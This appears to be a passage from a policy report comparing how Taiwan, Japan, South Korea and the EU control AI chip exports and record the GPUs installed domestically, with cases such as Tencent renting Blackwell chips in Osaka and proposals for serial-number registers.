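The Ministry of Economic Affairs (經濟部) can act quickly. On 5 November 2026 it amended its lists for North Korea and Iran with immediate effect, according to its own register of notices. The delay over AI chips therefore seems to have more to do with reaching agreement inside the government and with Washington than with legal procedure.

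### Does Taiwan copy the EU's list?

Taiwan does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement or the other three main export-control regimes, but it adopted the EU's dual-use list in 2009, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*. The EU has since added its own entries, known as the 500 series, outside those regimes.

Taiwan seems to have adopted at least some of them. In November 2025 the ministry proposed 18 additions in three categories: advanced 3D printing, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers. The additions included cooling systems and wafer-probing equipment for very low temperatures, according to Taipei Times (2025). A summary on Mondaq lists similar goods in the 500-series entries, such as metal 3D printers and cryogenic cooling systems. Taiwan's revision has been in force since 11 February 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei*.

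The overlap is suggestive, but there is no sign that Taiwan adopts the whole series automatically. A ministry official explaining the revision cited the international regimes and did not mention the EU. Taiwan reviews its lists every year and publishes its own notices, so a new EU entry has no effect there until the ministry adopts it. The revision did not settle the question of AI chips, as Kung's announcement eight months later shows.

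### Industry and Beijing

The June report quickly sent shares in Gigabyte down by as much as 3.2% and those in Asustek, another server maker, down by as much as 4.4%. By December companies also faced the new American licence requirement for Southeast Asia. Gigabyte had paused some server orders for the region, which accounts for 20–25% of its server business, while it waited for export licences, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). If Taiwan required permits too, many of the same shipments would need approval from both governments. The two could disagree over China, because Washington now allows some H200-class chips to go there under licence and Taipei would have to decide whether to let the servers leave.

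Some in the industry accept that companies should check their customers but want clearer guidance. They have suggested a certification scheme for supply chains free of Chinese involvement. This might help honest exporters choose their partners, but certifying a company provides little information about where a particular server ends up.

Taiwanese companies also have to consider Chinese law. Researchers at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warn that firms may face two incompatible sets of security rules. In April 2026 China introduced rules for retaliating against foreign sanctions, and these rules apply outside its borders. The researchers think Taiwanese engineers based in cities such as Shanghai could face a greater risk of legal action or of being stopped from leaving China. China remains an important customer, and chips and other information-technology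 parts make up more than 80% of what Taiwan sells there.

When Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's governing party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". Bloomberg expected wider controls to provoke another response from China. Taiwan's leaders have been uneasy about using chips as a political weapon. In 2025 they restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's representative office there, but reversed the decision two days later.

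### What could Taiwan record at the factory?

The way Taiwan lists AI servers matters more for tracking than the length of the prison sentence. If the ministry adds them to its general dual-use list, exporters will normally need a permit for every destination. They would then start declaring an end user to the government for servers going to Germany or Malaysia as well as China. If the ministry instead creates a China-only list, similar to the ones for Iran and Russia, it will receive this information only from exporters who declare that they are shipping to China. Smugglers would name another country, as the defendants in the August case allegedly did by routing servers through Japan and Indonesia.

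Even a general listing would leave large gaps. The big server makers are probably the most likely to have approved compliance programmes, so the ministry might grant them three-year permits covering many buyers. Their shipments to the United States and Japan might not need a permit. The ministry could still ask about individual sales if it knew which ones to ask about, since exporters must keep their documents for five years and provide information on the "eventual movement" of the goods on request.

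Adding serial numbers would make these files much more useful. The regulations do not list them among the standard application papers, but they let the ministry require "other documents". The ministry could perhaps use this power to ask for a list of the GPUs in each server. An official who found a server in the wrong country could then look up which company exported it and whom that company named as the end user.

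Taiwan could also start the record before export. In July 2026 the legislature's legal bureau recommended moving the point of control earlier to stop goods from taking detours, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前* (2026). Registration at the point of manufacture would take this idea as far as it can go. It might work like this:

1. TSMC and the packaging companies report how many AI chips they have finished for each designer.
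2. The server maker reports the serial number of each GPU and of the server it went into.
3. The exporter adds the buyer, the destination and the declared end user.
4. Officials compare the number of chips produced with the number exported, scrapped or still in Taiwan.

The comparison in the last step is the main advantage over a permit system. Permits cover only goods for which somebody applies. With production totals as well, officials could notice that chips were missing even if nobody had filed export papers for them.

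Taiwan could probably test this under existing law. The Foreign Trade Act allows the trade agency to request business documents from any exporter or importer and to inspect them, and companies that refuse face fines of up to NT$3 million. TSMC and the server makers all export, so the agency could audit a sample of their production and sales. A permanent duty to report every chip would probably need new regulations. Chip designers would worry about leaks, since the register would show how many chips each was making. However, the Act already requires people who handle such information to keep it confidential.

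The government has some experience building shared systems of this kind. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, a public research body, has identified controlled goods for the ministry for about 20 years. A database of its past findings, in use since February 2024, helps customs officers spot controlled goods at the border, according to 監察院 (2026), Taiwan's government watchdog. The database classifies types of goods and does not track individual items.

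A factory register would still cover only the first part of a chip's history. It would miss chips made elsewhere and depend on foreign companies or governments to report later sales. It could also miss servers assembled abroad. In the Super Micro case, the servers were allegedly built in the United States, shipped to Taiwan and then sent on to Southeast Asia. A register of Taiwanese server production would not have included them, although a record from TSMC might have included the chips inside. Registration also might not expose a customer that was secretly ordering for someone else, as happened when chips from TSMC ended up with Huawei.

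### Chips installed in Taiwan

Taiwan has less information about the chips that stay on the island. Neither the Foreign Trade Act nor the regulations under it require a data centre to report the AI chips it owns. If a Taiwanese company buys servers and runs them in Taiwan, it may never need an export permit for them.

Taiwan's closest equivalent to a domestic register is a set of rules for certain imports. When another country demands a guarantee before it lets sensitive goods leave, the Taiwanese importer applies for an International Import Certificate and states what the goods are for. An importer who sells the goods within Taiwan must tell the buyer in writing about the conditions attached to them. Changing the declared use or end user requires permission from the issuing authority and approval papers from the original exporter or its government.

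These rules create a paper trail that continues after customs clearance for goods with a certificate. But few AI chips are likely to have a certificate, because the United States does not require a licence for most ordinary sales to Taiwan. The ministry could model a domestic register of AI chips on this procedure, but it would first need an inventory of the chips already installed, including those that have never left the island.

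## What does Japan control and record?

Japan already has the kind of export control that Taiwan's government announced in October 2026. On 28 May 2025, Japan added AI chips, and the computers that contain them, to its general control list. A company now needs a licence to send a current Nvidia server out of Japan, whatever the destination. The government knows much less about the servers that stay in the country. It has fairly detailed files on chips it helped to pay for, but other owners do not seem to have a general duty to report what they hold.

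### The law and the ministry

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) grants the licences. METI applies the Act through two orders, one mainly for goods and one for technology (METI, 2025). The Act also covers brokers and sets compliance standards for exporters, according to a guide from CISTEC, a Japanese export-control association.

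Japan's control list for goods puts chips in category 7 and computers in category 8. A listed item needs a licence for every destination (Hamamoto 2026, *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*). Japan can add items without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2023 it used the Act to list 23 types of chipmaking equipment that the international regimes did not cover.

### Which AI chips need a licence?

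METI's table of the May 2025 changes lists two tests for an AI chip, both of which it must meet. Its total processing performance (TPP) must be at least 6,000, and it must be able to exchange data with chips other than memory at a combined rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The second test picks out chips designed to work together in large clusters.

Computers, electronic assemblies and components are on the list if they contain even one such chip. An AI server with eight H100s therefore needs a licence, and so does a single H100 circuit board taken out of it.

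The table below applies the May 2025 tests to five Nvidia chips, using rounded figures from the company's published specifications. The transfer speeds are for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. Other connections add too little to change the results.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer speed (GB/s) | In the stricter US class? | On Japan's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No | No |
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | Yes | No |
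| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Yes | No |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |

Japan's list covers the most powerful chips but leaves out some that the United States restricts, such as the A100 and H800. The A100's processing performance falls between the American threshold of 4,800 and the Japanese threshold of 6,000. The H800 matches the H100 on this measure, but Nvidia slowed its connections so that it could sell the chip in China under an earlier American rule that tested transfer speed. The United States has since dropped that test.

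METI changed its definition of TPP in a notice that took effect on 14 February 2026. The new formula follows the American one. A chip reaches 6,000 if it performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 375 trillion 16-bit ones. Exporters must use the chip's speed for ordinary calculations, not the higher speed it can reach by skipping zeros in the data. The notice also drops an instruction on how to measure transfer speed, so METI may have changed or removed the second test. That could bring the H800 onto the list. The A100 would stay off it as long as the threshold is 6,000.

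Matching the American formula should make it easier to get the data needed to classify processors. In comments on the draft rule, CISTEC (2025) said that Japanese computer makers do not design or make these processors and mostly buy them from American companies. They classify the processors using the suppliers' information, which they check against technical documents and benchmark results. CISTEC worried that American suppliers would not understand why they should provide extra data for a different Japanese measure.

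### Sending a server abroad again

Suppose an operator in Osaka bought H100 servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer in 2024 and now wants to sell them to a company in Malaysia. The operator would need a licence from METI because the servers would be leaving Japan, even though they originally came from abroad. Since November 2026, it would also need a licence from the United States.

METI's regional offices handle applications to export individual chips to one group of destinations, and its Tokyo headquarters handles the rest. If the seller applies, METI learns about a sale that would have gone unreported if the buyer had been in Japan. Taiwanese prosecutors say smugglers have already used Japan as a stop on the way to China.

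Some Japanese exporters hold bulk licences, which cover many shipments. For certain goods, they must report their shipments every six months, and METI can ask for details between reports. METI's later correction to the notice lists goods subject to this reporting, most of which are for semiconductor factories, not data centres. One entry of particular interest for chip tracking covers machine tools with a device that detects whether they have been moved, for export to a group of countries that includes India, Malaysia and Singapore.

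Japan therefore already links an easier licence to a location safeguard inside the product. METI could perhaps do the same for AI servers by offering exporters a bulk licence in exchange for location checks and regular reports. This would be harder for servers than for machine tools, because data-centre operators often swap and rearrange servers, while a factory seldom has reason to move a machine tool.

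Repairs could leave a gap in the records. Japan exempts some repaired goods from the licence requirement when they go back to the foreign customer that originally bought them from Japan. METI counts a one-for-one replacement as a repair. If the exemption applies to AI servers, a customer could send back a faulty GPU and receive one with a different serial number without a new licence. A chip register would need to record such replacements.

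Japan has little legal control over a server once it has left the country, because Japan has no real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. If the Malaysian company later sold the Osaka operator's servers to a buyer in another country, the United States could require a licence for that sale, but METI probably could not.

### Chips below the threshold

Japan's catch-all control, which the government revised on 9 October 2025, covers unlisted chips such as the A100. The revision divided unlisted goods into two categories by how likely they are to have a military use (law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025).

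The higher-risk category includes integrated circuits. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an exporter of these goods must now get a licence before exporting them if it decides there is a significant risk that someone will use them to develop conventional weapons. Previously, says Hamamoto, exporters of ordinary chips to most countries did not have to make such checks unless METI sent them a notice. METI can now also send notices about exports to Japan's most trusted partners, in case the goods are going on to another country.

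Under the revision, a loose chip such as an A100 might get more scrutiny than a server containing eight of them. Customs codes determine which goods are in the higher-risk category, and the six groups of goods that Hamamoto lists include integrated circuits and inspection equipment but not computers.

METI (2025) also publishes an End User List of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons development. The October revision added 87 names, bringing the total to 835 in 15 countries and regions, according to MLex's *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns* (2025). For the first time, the list included organisations of concern for conventional weapons. Exporters are expected to look closely at a listed buyer and the intended use, but listing is not a ban.

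The catch-all control and the End User List both concern weapons. CSIS noted in early 2025 that Japan's list covered only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. The October revision widened the military coverage, but a Chinese company that wanted A100s to train a commercial chatbot would probably still not meet the criteria.

Hamamoto's review found no further change to these controls up to 6 November 2026. METI was consulting on another package until 18 November, but had not set a date for it to take effect.

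### Chips the government helped to buy

Japan's best records of chips inside the country probably come from subsidies. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, the government supports companies that expand the supply of products it considers critical, including cloud computing. If METI approves a cloud company's supply plan, the company can receive up to half the cost of GPU servers and their networking, cooling and power equipment. The public research agency NEDO administers the money.

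Applicants provide an itemised breakdown of costs, so officials can see what kind of hardware the government is paying for. In April 2024, for example, METI approved up to ¥50.1 billion for Sakura Internet, which planned to have about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2027. Companies with approved plans must also report regularly on their progress. Plans can change, so these reports are better evidence than the plans of what a company has installed.

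Subsidies also restrict resale. Japanese grant conditions generally require recipients to keep a ledger of the equipment, with quantities, purchase dates and locations. Recipients need permission to sell, lend or pledge it as collateral until a set period has passed. While these conditions apply, the government knows who holds the equipment and where, and the holder must ask before transferring it, which is much of what a chip register would provide.

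These files are incomplete as a national inventory because they leave out any company that buys servers with its own money, and the resale conditions eventually expire. A ledger may also list servers by model and quantity without giving each GPU's serial number. METI could easily improve these records by requiring serial numbers as a condition of future grants, since companies already have them and would have a strong reason to comply.

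The government knows most about machines that public bodies own. ABCI 3.0, a supercomputer at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Officials can get an exact chip count for such systems from purchase contracts and asset records.

Japan's energy conservation law also requires private companies to file annual reports if they use energy equivalent to at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year. That is roughly 0.7 megawatts of continuous electricity use, enough to run about 700 H100s with their cooling and other equipment. The reports cover energy use and efficiency, not chips, but an official looking for large AI clusters could use them to decide which companies to ask.

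The AI Promotion Act of 2025 would not require those companies to answer. The Act tells the government to support AI research, encourage shared computing facilities and study how people use and misuse AI. It expects companies to cooperate, but sets no penalties and gives the government no power to demand hardware records. The government could base a voluntary survey on the Act, but would probably need new legislation for a compulsory register.

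### Tencent and the chips in Osaka

Even a compulsory register might not show who was using the chips. In late 2025, Barron's and the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent was using Nvidia chips in Japan that it could not legally have bought for use in China.

The B200 chips belonged to Datasection, a Tokyo company that had moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure the year before. It kept them in a data centre near Osaka and rented out their computing power, according to Benzinga's (2025) summary of the Financial Times report.

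Datasection had announced deals for 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a generation that includes the B200 and B300, for sites in Osaka and Sydney. It described the customer only as "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers". Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan told Barron's the customer was Tencent.

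The Financial Times also named Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. In the passage that Wccftech quotes, the newspaper says Datasection's contracts with Tencent were worth more than $1.2 billion and gave Tencent access to a significant portion of the 15,000 chips. The two companies dealt through a third party.

Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable. The identification of Tencent therefore depends on anonymous sources, although two news organisations reported it. Nvidia said that the export rules allowed such cloud services by design and that winning their business helped to maintain American leadership in technology.

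The arrangement seems to have been lawful in both countries. Tencent was renting the chips, not buying them, and BIS did not yet restrict renting. *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, describes the deal as a loophole that broke no current rules but worried American lawmakers.

The servers stayed in Osaka, so no goods were exported under Japanese law. METI's list also covers technology for using high-performance computers, so Datasection might have needed a licence to send controlled technical information to a customer abroad. But the May 2025 changes do not mention renting out computing time.

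### What a register would have shown

Datasection publishes a good deal about its hardware. According to DIGITIMES, it said it got servers for its B300 cluster from the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec. In 2026 it announced that B300 servers from another Taiwanese company, Compal, had begun to arrive at what it calls Japan's first dedicated AI data centre (Telecompaper's *DataSection deploys Nvidia B300 GPU servers to Japan's first AI data centre*).

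Datasection disclosed that it plans to install 587 servers, each with eight B200 GPUs, at a site near Bangkok, for a total of 4,696 GPUs. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* names ASRock Rack as the supplier but describes the customer only as a US-based company, so the public can't find out who will use the GPUs.

A register of locations would have had the same limitation in Osaka. Its entry might have listed each chip's model and serial number, Datasection as the holder and the data centre's address. An inspector could have found every chip in place, and the entry would have been correct without indicating any link to Tencent.

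Adding a field for the customer might not have helped either. If Datasection's contract was with the third party, it could truthfully have entered that company's name. To find Tencent, an official would have needed to follow the contracts to the final user and see how much computing power that user consumed. Datasection could have supplied part of this information, but the third party might have had to supply the rest.

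Chinese companies kept renting chips abroad for most of 2026. In early October, Tencent agreed to pay Oracle $7 billion over five years for access to about 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) reported that American rules still permitted such leases.

The American rule of 19 November 2026 changed this. Its licence threshold for serving Chinese companies equals about 330 B200s, or roughly 2% of Datasection's 15,000 chips. If Tencent is still using a significant portion of them, the service will need an American licence to continue after the February 2027 deadline.

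The rule could also affect the Bangkok project, since Thailand is one of the five countries it covers. The exception for American companies would not seem to apply, because the buyer is Datasection and only its customer is American.

Japan has not announced a matching rule on remote access. Datasection now has a strong reason to find out who its customers really are, but it would give that information to BIS in a licence application, and METI might never see it. METI could require companies that receive subsidies to report any foreign customer that rents more than a certain amount of computing power. It would need a new legal power to require the same of operators that build without public money.

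## What does South Korea control and record?

South Korea requires a licence to export AI chips, and in the summer of 2026 its list used the same two tests as Japan's list of May 2025. The government keeps fairly detailed records of the GPUs it has bought for researchers and start-ups. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver plan to install about four times as many, but the government has little information about those GPUs beyond the companies' own announcements.

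### How the licensing system works

South Korea calls export-controlled goods *strategic items*. It introduced licences for them in 1989 and now controls them under the Foreign Trade Act. *The 27th Asian Export Control Seminar* (2020), a Korean presentation, dates the catch-all control to 2003, the online licensing system Yestrade to 2005, and KOSTI, the agency that classifies goods, to 2007. The trade ministry writes the rules and is the main authority for dual-use goods.

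An exporter must first find out whether its product is on the list. It can ask KOSTI for an expert ruling or classify the product itself in Yestrade. According to KOSTI's self-classification manual, *Yestrade 자가판정 시스템 이용 매뉴얼* (2026), users search by keyword, answer a set of questions and then register the result. The system therefore holds a record of what kind of product a company makes or sells, but this record doesn't track individual chips.

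Customs officers have a list of the tariff codes that may cover strategic items. When they select a shipment for examination, they ask for its classification form, according to *Self-Classification of Strategic Items* (2022), a guide by a Korean customs attorney. Even exporters of ordinary goods should be able to produce one. If officers don't select a shipment, they may never see the form. The law firm Yulchon (2026) notes that the Act also provides for criminal enforcement.

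The catch-all control requires a *situational licence* for some unlisted goods. It is strictest for Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. The number of items that need such a licence for Russia has risen from 57 in 2022 to 1,402, according to the law firm Hwawoo. China is not in the strictest group, and South Korea's end-use controls focused on weapons and military uses, as Japan's did, when CSIS surveyed them in 2025. A Korean company could therefore probably sell unlisted chips to a commercial AI developer in Shanghai without a Korean licence, though it might still need an American one.

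### AI chips and servers

The Korean entry for AI chips is 3A903. Its thresholds, a TPP of 6,000 and a transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second, match Japan's. In July 2026 the trade ministry proposed replacing it with a new entry, 3A501.a.16, which would drop the transfer-speed threshold. Another entry, 4A507, would cover computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such chips.

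The ministry planned to bring the changes into force on 1 September 2026, according to *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026) by the Seoul law firm BKL. BKL wrote this before the consultation closed, so the final text may differ. BKL describes the computer controls as a reorganisation, which suggests that AI servers were already on the list.

The proposal matters most for powerful chips with slow connections. It would add Nvidia's H800 to the list, for example, but not the A100, whose TPP is too low. BKL warns that makers of other AI accelerators may also need a licence for products they could once export freely.

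South Korea can make such changes without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. A July 2024 amendment to the Act's enforcement decree gave the government a legal basis for controls outside the international regimes, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025).

The July proposal also includes duties useful for tracking. Exporters would have to verify the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and the end user before applying for a licence. If they later came to doubt a customer's identity or plans, they would have to suspend exports to that customer and consult the licensing authority, even after completing a sale. They would also have to consult it before agreeing to let a customer resell or re-export the goods. BKL says exporters already accept these duties in a signed undertaking, so the change is mainly one of form.

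A Korean server maker might therefore have to tell the government about a planned resale in Malaysia years after the original export. But this works only if the customer asks for permission, which a smuggler presumably wouldn't do.

At a briefing in November 2026, a KOSTI researcher said the agency had already classified some cloud services and online software as strategic items, according to ZDNet Korea's *"해외서 AI 접속만 해도 수출통제?"* (2026). This goes further than anything Japan has announced. Those services may have qualified because of the software or technology they delivered, so renting out GPUs doesn't necessarily need a licence.

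### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. Two of Nvidia's three HBM suppliers are Korean, so the government could have a large influence on AI chip production, but it does not seem to control HBM exports as it does AI chips. The entry for AI chips uses TPP, which measures calculations, so it would not cover memory sold on its own. BKL's summary of the July proposal mentions no separate entry for HBM.

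In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS points out that this restricts sales even when the memory ships from South Korea. SK Hynix and Samsung therefore have to apply to the US government to sell restricted HBM to a Chinese customer. The South Korean government may learn of the sale only from a customs declaration.

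CSIS says the United States might exempt South Korea if it adopted equivalent controls. Licence applications would then presumably go to South Korea's trade ministry, which would gain a record it now lacks. The government would also have to take responsibility for refusing sales to China, which may be one reason for it to leave the job to BIS. However, CSIS cites an industry report that South Korea has repeatedly used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies transferring know-how to China.

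Officials could also use HBM sales to check how many AI chips are made. A B200, for example, contains eight stacks of HBM. If SK Hynix and Samsung reported how many stacks they had sold to each customer, officials could estimate how many GPUs the packaging plants should have produced. The estimate would be rough without figures from Micron, the third supplier.

Samsung also makes chips for other companies, so the American rules for foundries apply to it. BIS's November 2026 rule sharply narrowed a fast track that foundries used for chips from designers in third countries. 전자신문's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) reports that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies, and that it could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms.

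### GPUs the government bought

The science ministry buys GPUs through cloud companies, which install and run them. Its first purchase, in 2025, cost about 1.46 trillion won (roughly US$1.1 billion). *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database, gives the number of chips at each company.

| Cloud company | GPUs | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
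| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200 | 6,120 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200 | 2,296 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200 | 2,040 |

The companies use the rest themselves. Officials have allocated 10,104 of the government's GPUs to 215 projects in industry, universities, research institutes and national AI programmes, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*.

The research teams get computing time on chips that stay in the cloud companies' data centres, so they have no equipment to return. *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026) reports that each team in a trial that began in October 2026 could use 8 to 32 B300 GPUs for 43 days.

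The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs the programme, also monitors how much the teams use their GPUs. If a project uses less than 20% of its allocation for two months in a row, its team must explain why, and after a review NIPA can give the GPUs to someone else (이 (2026), in *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분*). NIPA announced this rule in its plan for 2027, when it expects to have 16,832 GPUs for government programmes.

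Average use of the chips rose from 26.8% in March 2026 to 51.5% in September. Telecompaper's headline describes the other half as unused, but the science ministry says even experienced users reach only 50–60%. For tracking, having these figures matters more than how high they are. NIPA knows which projects are using the chips, which a list of serial numbers would not show.

### What does "secured" mean?

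In October 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that South Korea would add more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. The government would get 50,000, Naver 60,000, and Samsung, SK and Hyundai 50,000 each. Nvidia reaffirmed the plan in November 2026 after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026).

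A year after the announcement, most of these chips were still only planned. The best evidence is data that the science ministry and NIPA gave to Choi Hyung-doo, an opposition lawmaker, for a parliamentary audit. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026) reports the details.

| Group of GPUs | Number | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First government purchase | 13,100 | In service |
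| National supercomputer no. 6 | 8,500 | Being installed |
| Second government purchase, delivered | 2,600 | Being installed |
| Second government purchase, undelivered | 7,100 | Due by February 2027 |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 | Planned; centre due to open at the end of 2028 |
| Company plans | 210,000 | No complete schedule |

About 24,200 government GPUs were in service or being installed, around 9% of the 260,000. The data don't show how many of the companies' chips had arrived.

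The official totals are harder to use than this table. In October the ministry said it had secured about 35,000 GPUs, but it was counting contracts and orders, and it had converted next-generation chips that had yet to arrive into B200 equivalents. A month later the science minister said that about 21,000 of the 35,000 were secured and the other 14,000 would arrive by early 2027 (안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*), so "secured" now seemed to mean delivered.

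Converting GPU counts to B200 equivalents can change them a lot. The second purchase was for 9,704 GPUs, but Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) puts the year's purchases at about 19,000 B200 equivalents. This unit is sensible for planning research, but an inspector checking a data centre would need the actual number of chips.

It isn't clear which chips count towards the 260,000 that Nvidia promised. When the first purchase began to arrive in December 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Initial Batch of Nvidia GPUs Arrives in Korea* described it as separate from that promise, but in the audit data it counts towards the government's share of 50,000.

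Like METI in Japan, the ministry could ask for serial numbers in return for its money. For the second purchase, it paid half in advance and planned to pay the rest after checking that the GPUs had arrived. It could collect the serial numbers during that check.

### What the companies have to report

The science ministry told Choi that no agreement with the government covered the 210,000 private GPUs and that the companies had only announced their plans. The ministry gave no yearly figures, saying they were undecided or trade secrets. SK Telecom expects to start services in stages from 2029, Samsung will add GPUs over several years, and Hyundai has yet to work out the details.

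In November the ministry was checking delivery schedules with Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies, according to 안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의⋯"GPU 공급 차질 無"*. Officials could learn a good deal about new chips from these contacts, but companies can apparently keep their numbers secret. Officials also learn little this way about GPUs that Korean companies bought before the 2025 plan, so nobody can work out from these figures what share of the country's AI chips the government knows about.

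The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does little to fill this gap. Its safety duties for the largest AI systems apply when the total computation used in training reaches 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 10,000 B200s running at 40% of its maximum 16-bit speed would take about four months to reach that total. Developers of these systems have to assess and manage risks and report the results to the science ministry.

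The Act does not require a list of the chips. Its threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which would be the same whether the developer trained it in Seoul or in a rented data centre in Texas. A company could own tens of thousands of GPUs and never reach the threshold if it only ran existing models on them or rented them to many small customers.

South Korea's data-centre rules give officials more information about buildings than about chips, as they were not designed to count GPUs. Since 2024, new sites that plan to draw at least 10 megawatts have generally needed an assessment of their effect on the electricity grid. Ten megawatts is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, so these assessments could help officials find large clusters. Large data centres also come under disaster-management rules, which lawmakers tightened after a fire in 2022 disrupted Kakao's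 services.

### Diversion

South Korea does not seem to have had a public case of AI chip smuggling on the scale of those in Taiwan. This is only weak evidence that no chips have been smuggled out. Someone who bought used servers within South Korea could try to send them abroad under a false description, and customs officers might not notice unless they chose to inspect the shipment.

The GPUs that the government bought would be harder to divert. They are in the data centres of a few large cloud companies, and if someone removed a server, a research team would probably notice that it had lost computing time.

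## What does the European Union control at its border and count inside it?

The European Union's common export list has covered powerful AI chips and servers containing them since 15 November 2025. A company in Frankfurt needs a licence to send an H100 server to Malaysia, but it can normally sell the same server to a buyer in Warsaw without telling any authority. EU law does not require a count of AI chips. Officials can learn something about the chips through rules on energy, chip shortages and AI safety, but most of the information these rules provide is about buildings, companies or AI models.

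### One list and 27 licensing systems

Regulation 2021/821 applies directly in every member state. Its Annex I lists *dual-use items*, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Like Japan's general control list, the annex applies to exports to every destination outside the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually updates the annex at least once a year, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission’s delegated Regulation updating Annex I*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have two months to object.

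Member states, rather than the Commission, issue the licences. An exporter normally applies to the member state where it is established. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, or 3% of all goods exported from the EU. That total includes everything from machine tools to chemicals, so it cannot be used to estimate the number of AI chips.

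Governments collect much less information about some exports than others. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user, while a global licence can cover several buyers or countries. Any exporter that meets the conditions can instead use a general authorisation. The broadest of these covers most listed goods going to the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and a few other close partners, but not to South Korea or Taiwan. The Finnish foreign ministry's *Decree on Certain Documents Related to Export Control of Dual-Use Items* requires a company using an EU general authorisation for the first time to give the authorisation's number and its own contact details. The Finnish government may therefore know less about an AI server going to Japan than about one going to South Korea.

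Exporters have to keep more detailed records than they submit. Article 27 of the regulation requires them to record the goods, the quantity, the recipient and, where they know it, the end use and end user. They must keep these records for at least five years and produce them on request.

Finland could probably turn its Article 27 records into something close to a register of exported chips. The *Act on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024) lets Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs specify by decree what the records must contain, which could perhaps include the serial number of every GPU. The ministry and Finnish Customs can also demand essential information from exporters and anyone else involved in a controlled transaction, and can fine those who refuse.

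### Why the EU added its own entries

Until 2025, the EU mostly copied its dual-use control list, Annex I, from the international export-control regimes, so one country could block an addition. In January 2024, a Commission white paper called for a way to control items when most members of a regime supported doing so but a few had blocked it. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* says the white paper identified Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets the Commission amend Annex I, as a possible route.

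Article 17(1) ties amendments to commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes, so the Commission could not add items freely. It therefore treated an agreement among the member states as such a commitment. *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, describes the new entries as commitments that the member states accepted, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, "to control additional items uniformly". The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* says more plainly that the regimes had not agreed unanimously on some of the items.

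People call these entries the *500 series* because they are numbered from 500 upwards. The Commission adopted the first large set in September 2025, in Delegated Regulation 2025/2003. The set covers AI chips, quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some metal 3D printers.

The Netherlands had already restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* argues that moving such decisions to the EU should keep member states from facing that pressure alone. This holds for decisions about the list of controlled goods, but each government still decides on its own companies' licence applications. American or Chinese officials who want a particular sale approved or blocked would still have a reason to approach The Hague or Berlin.

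### Are current AI chips on the list?

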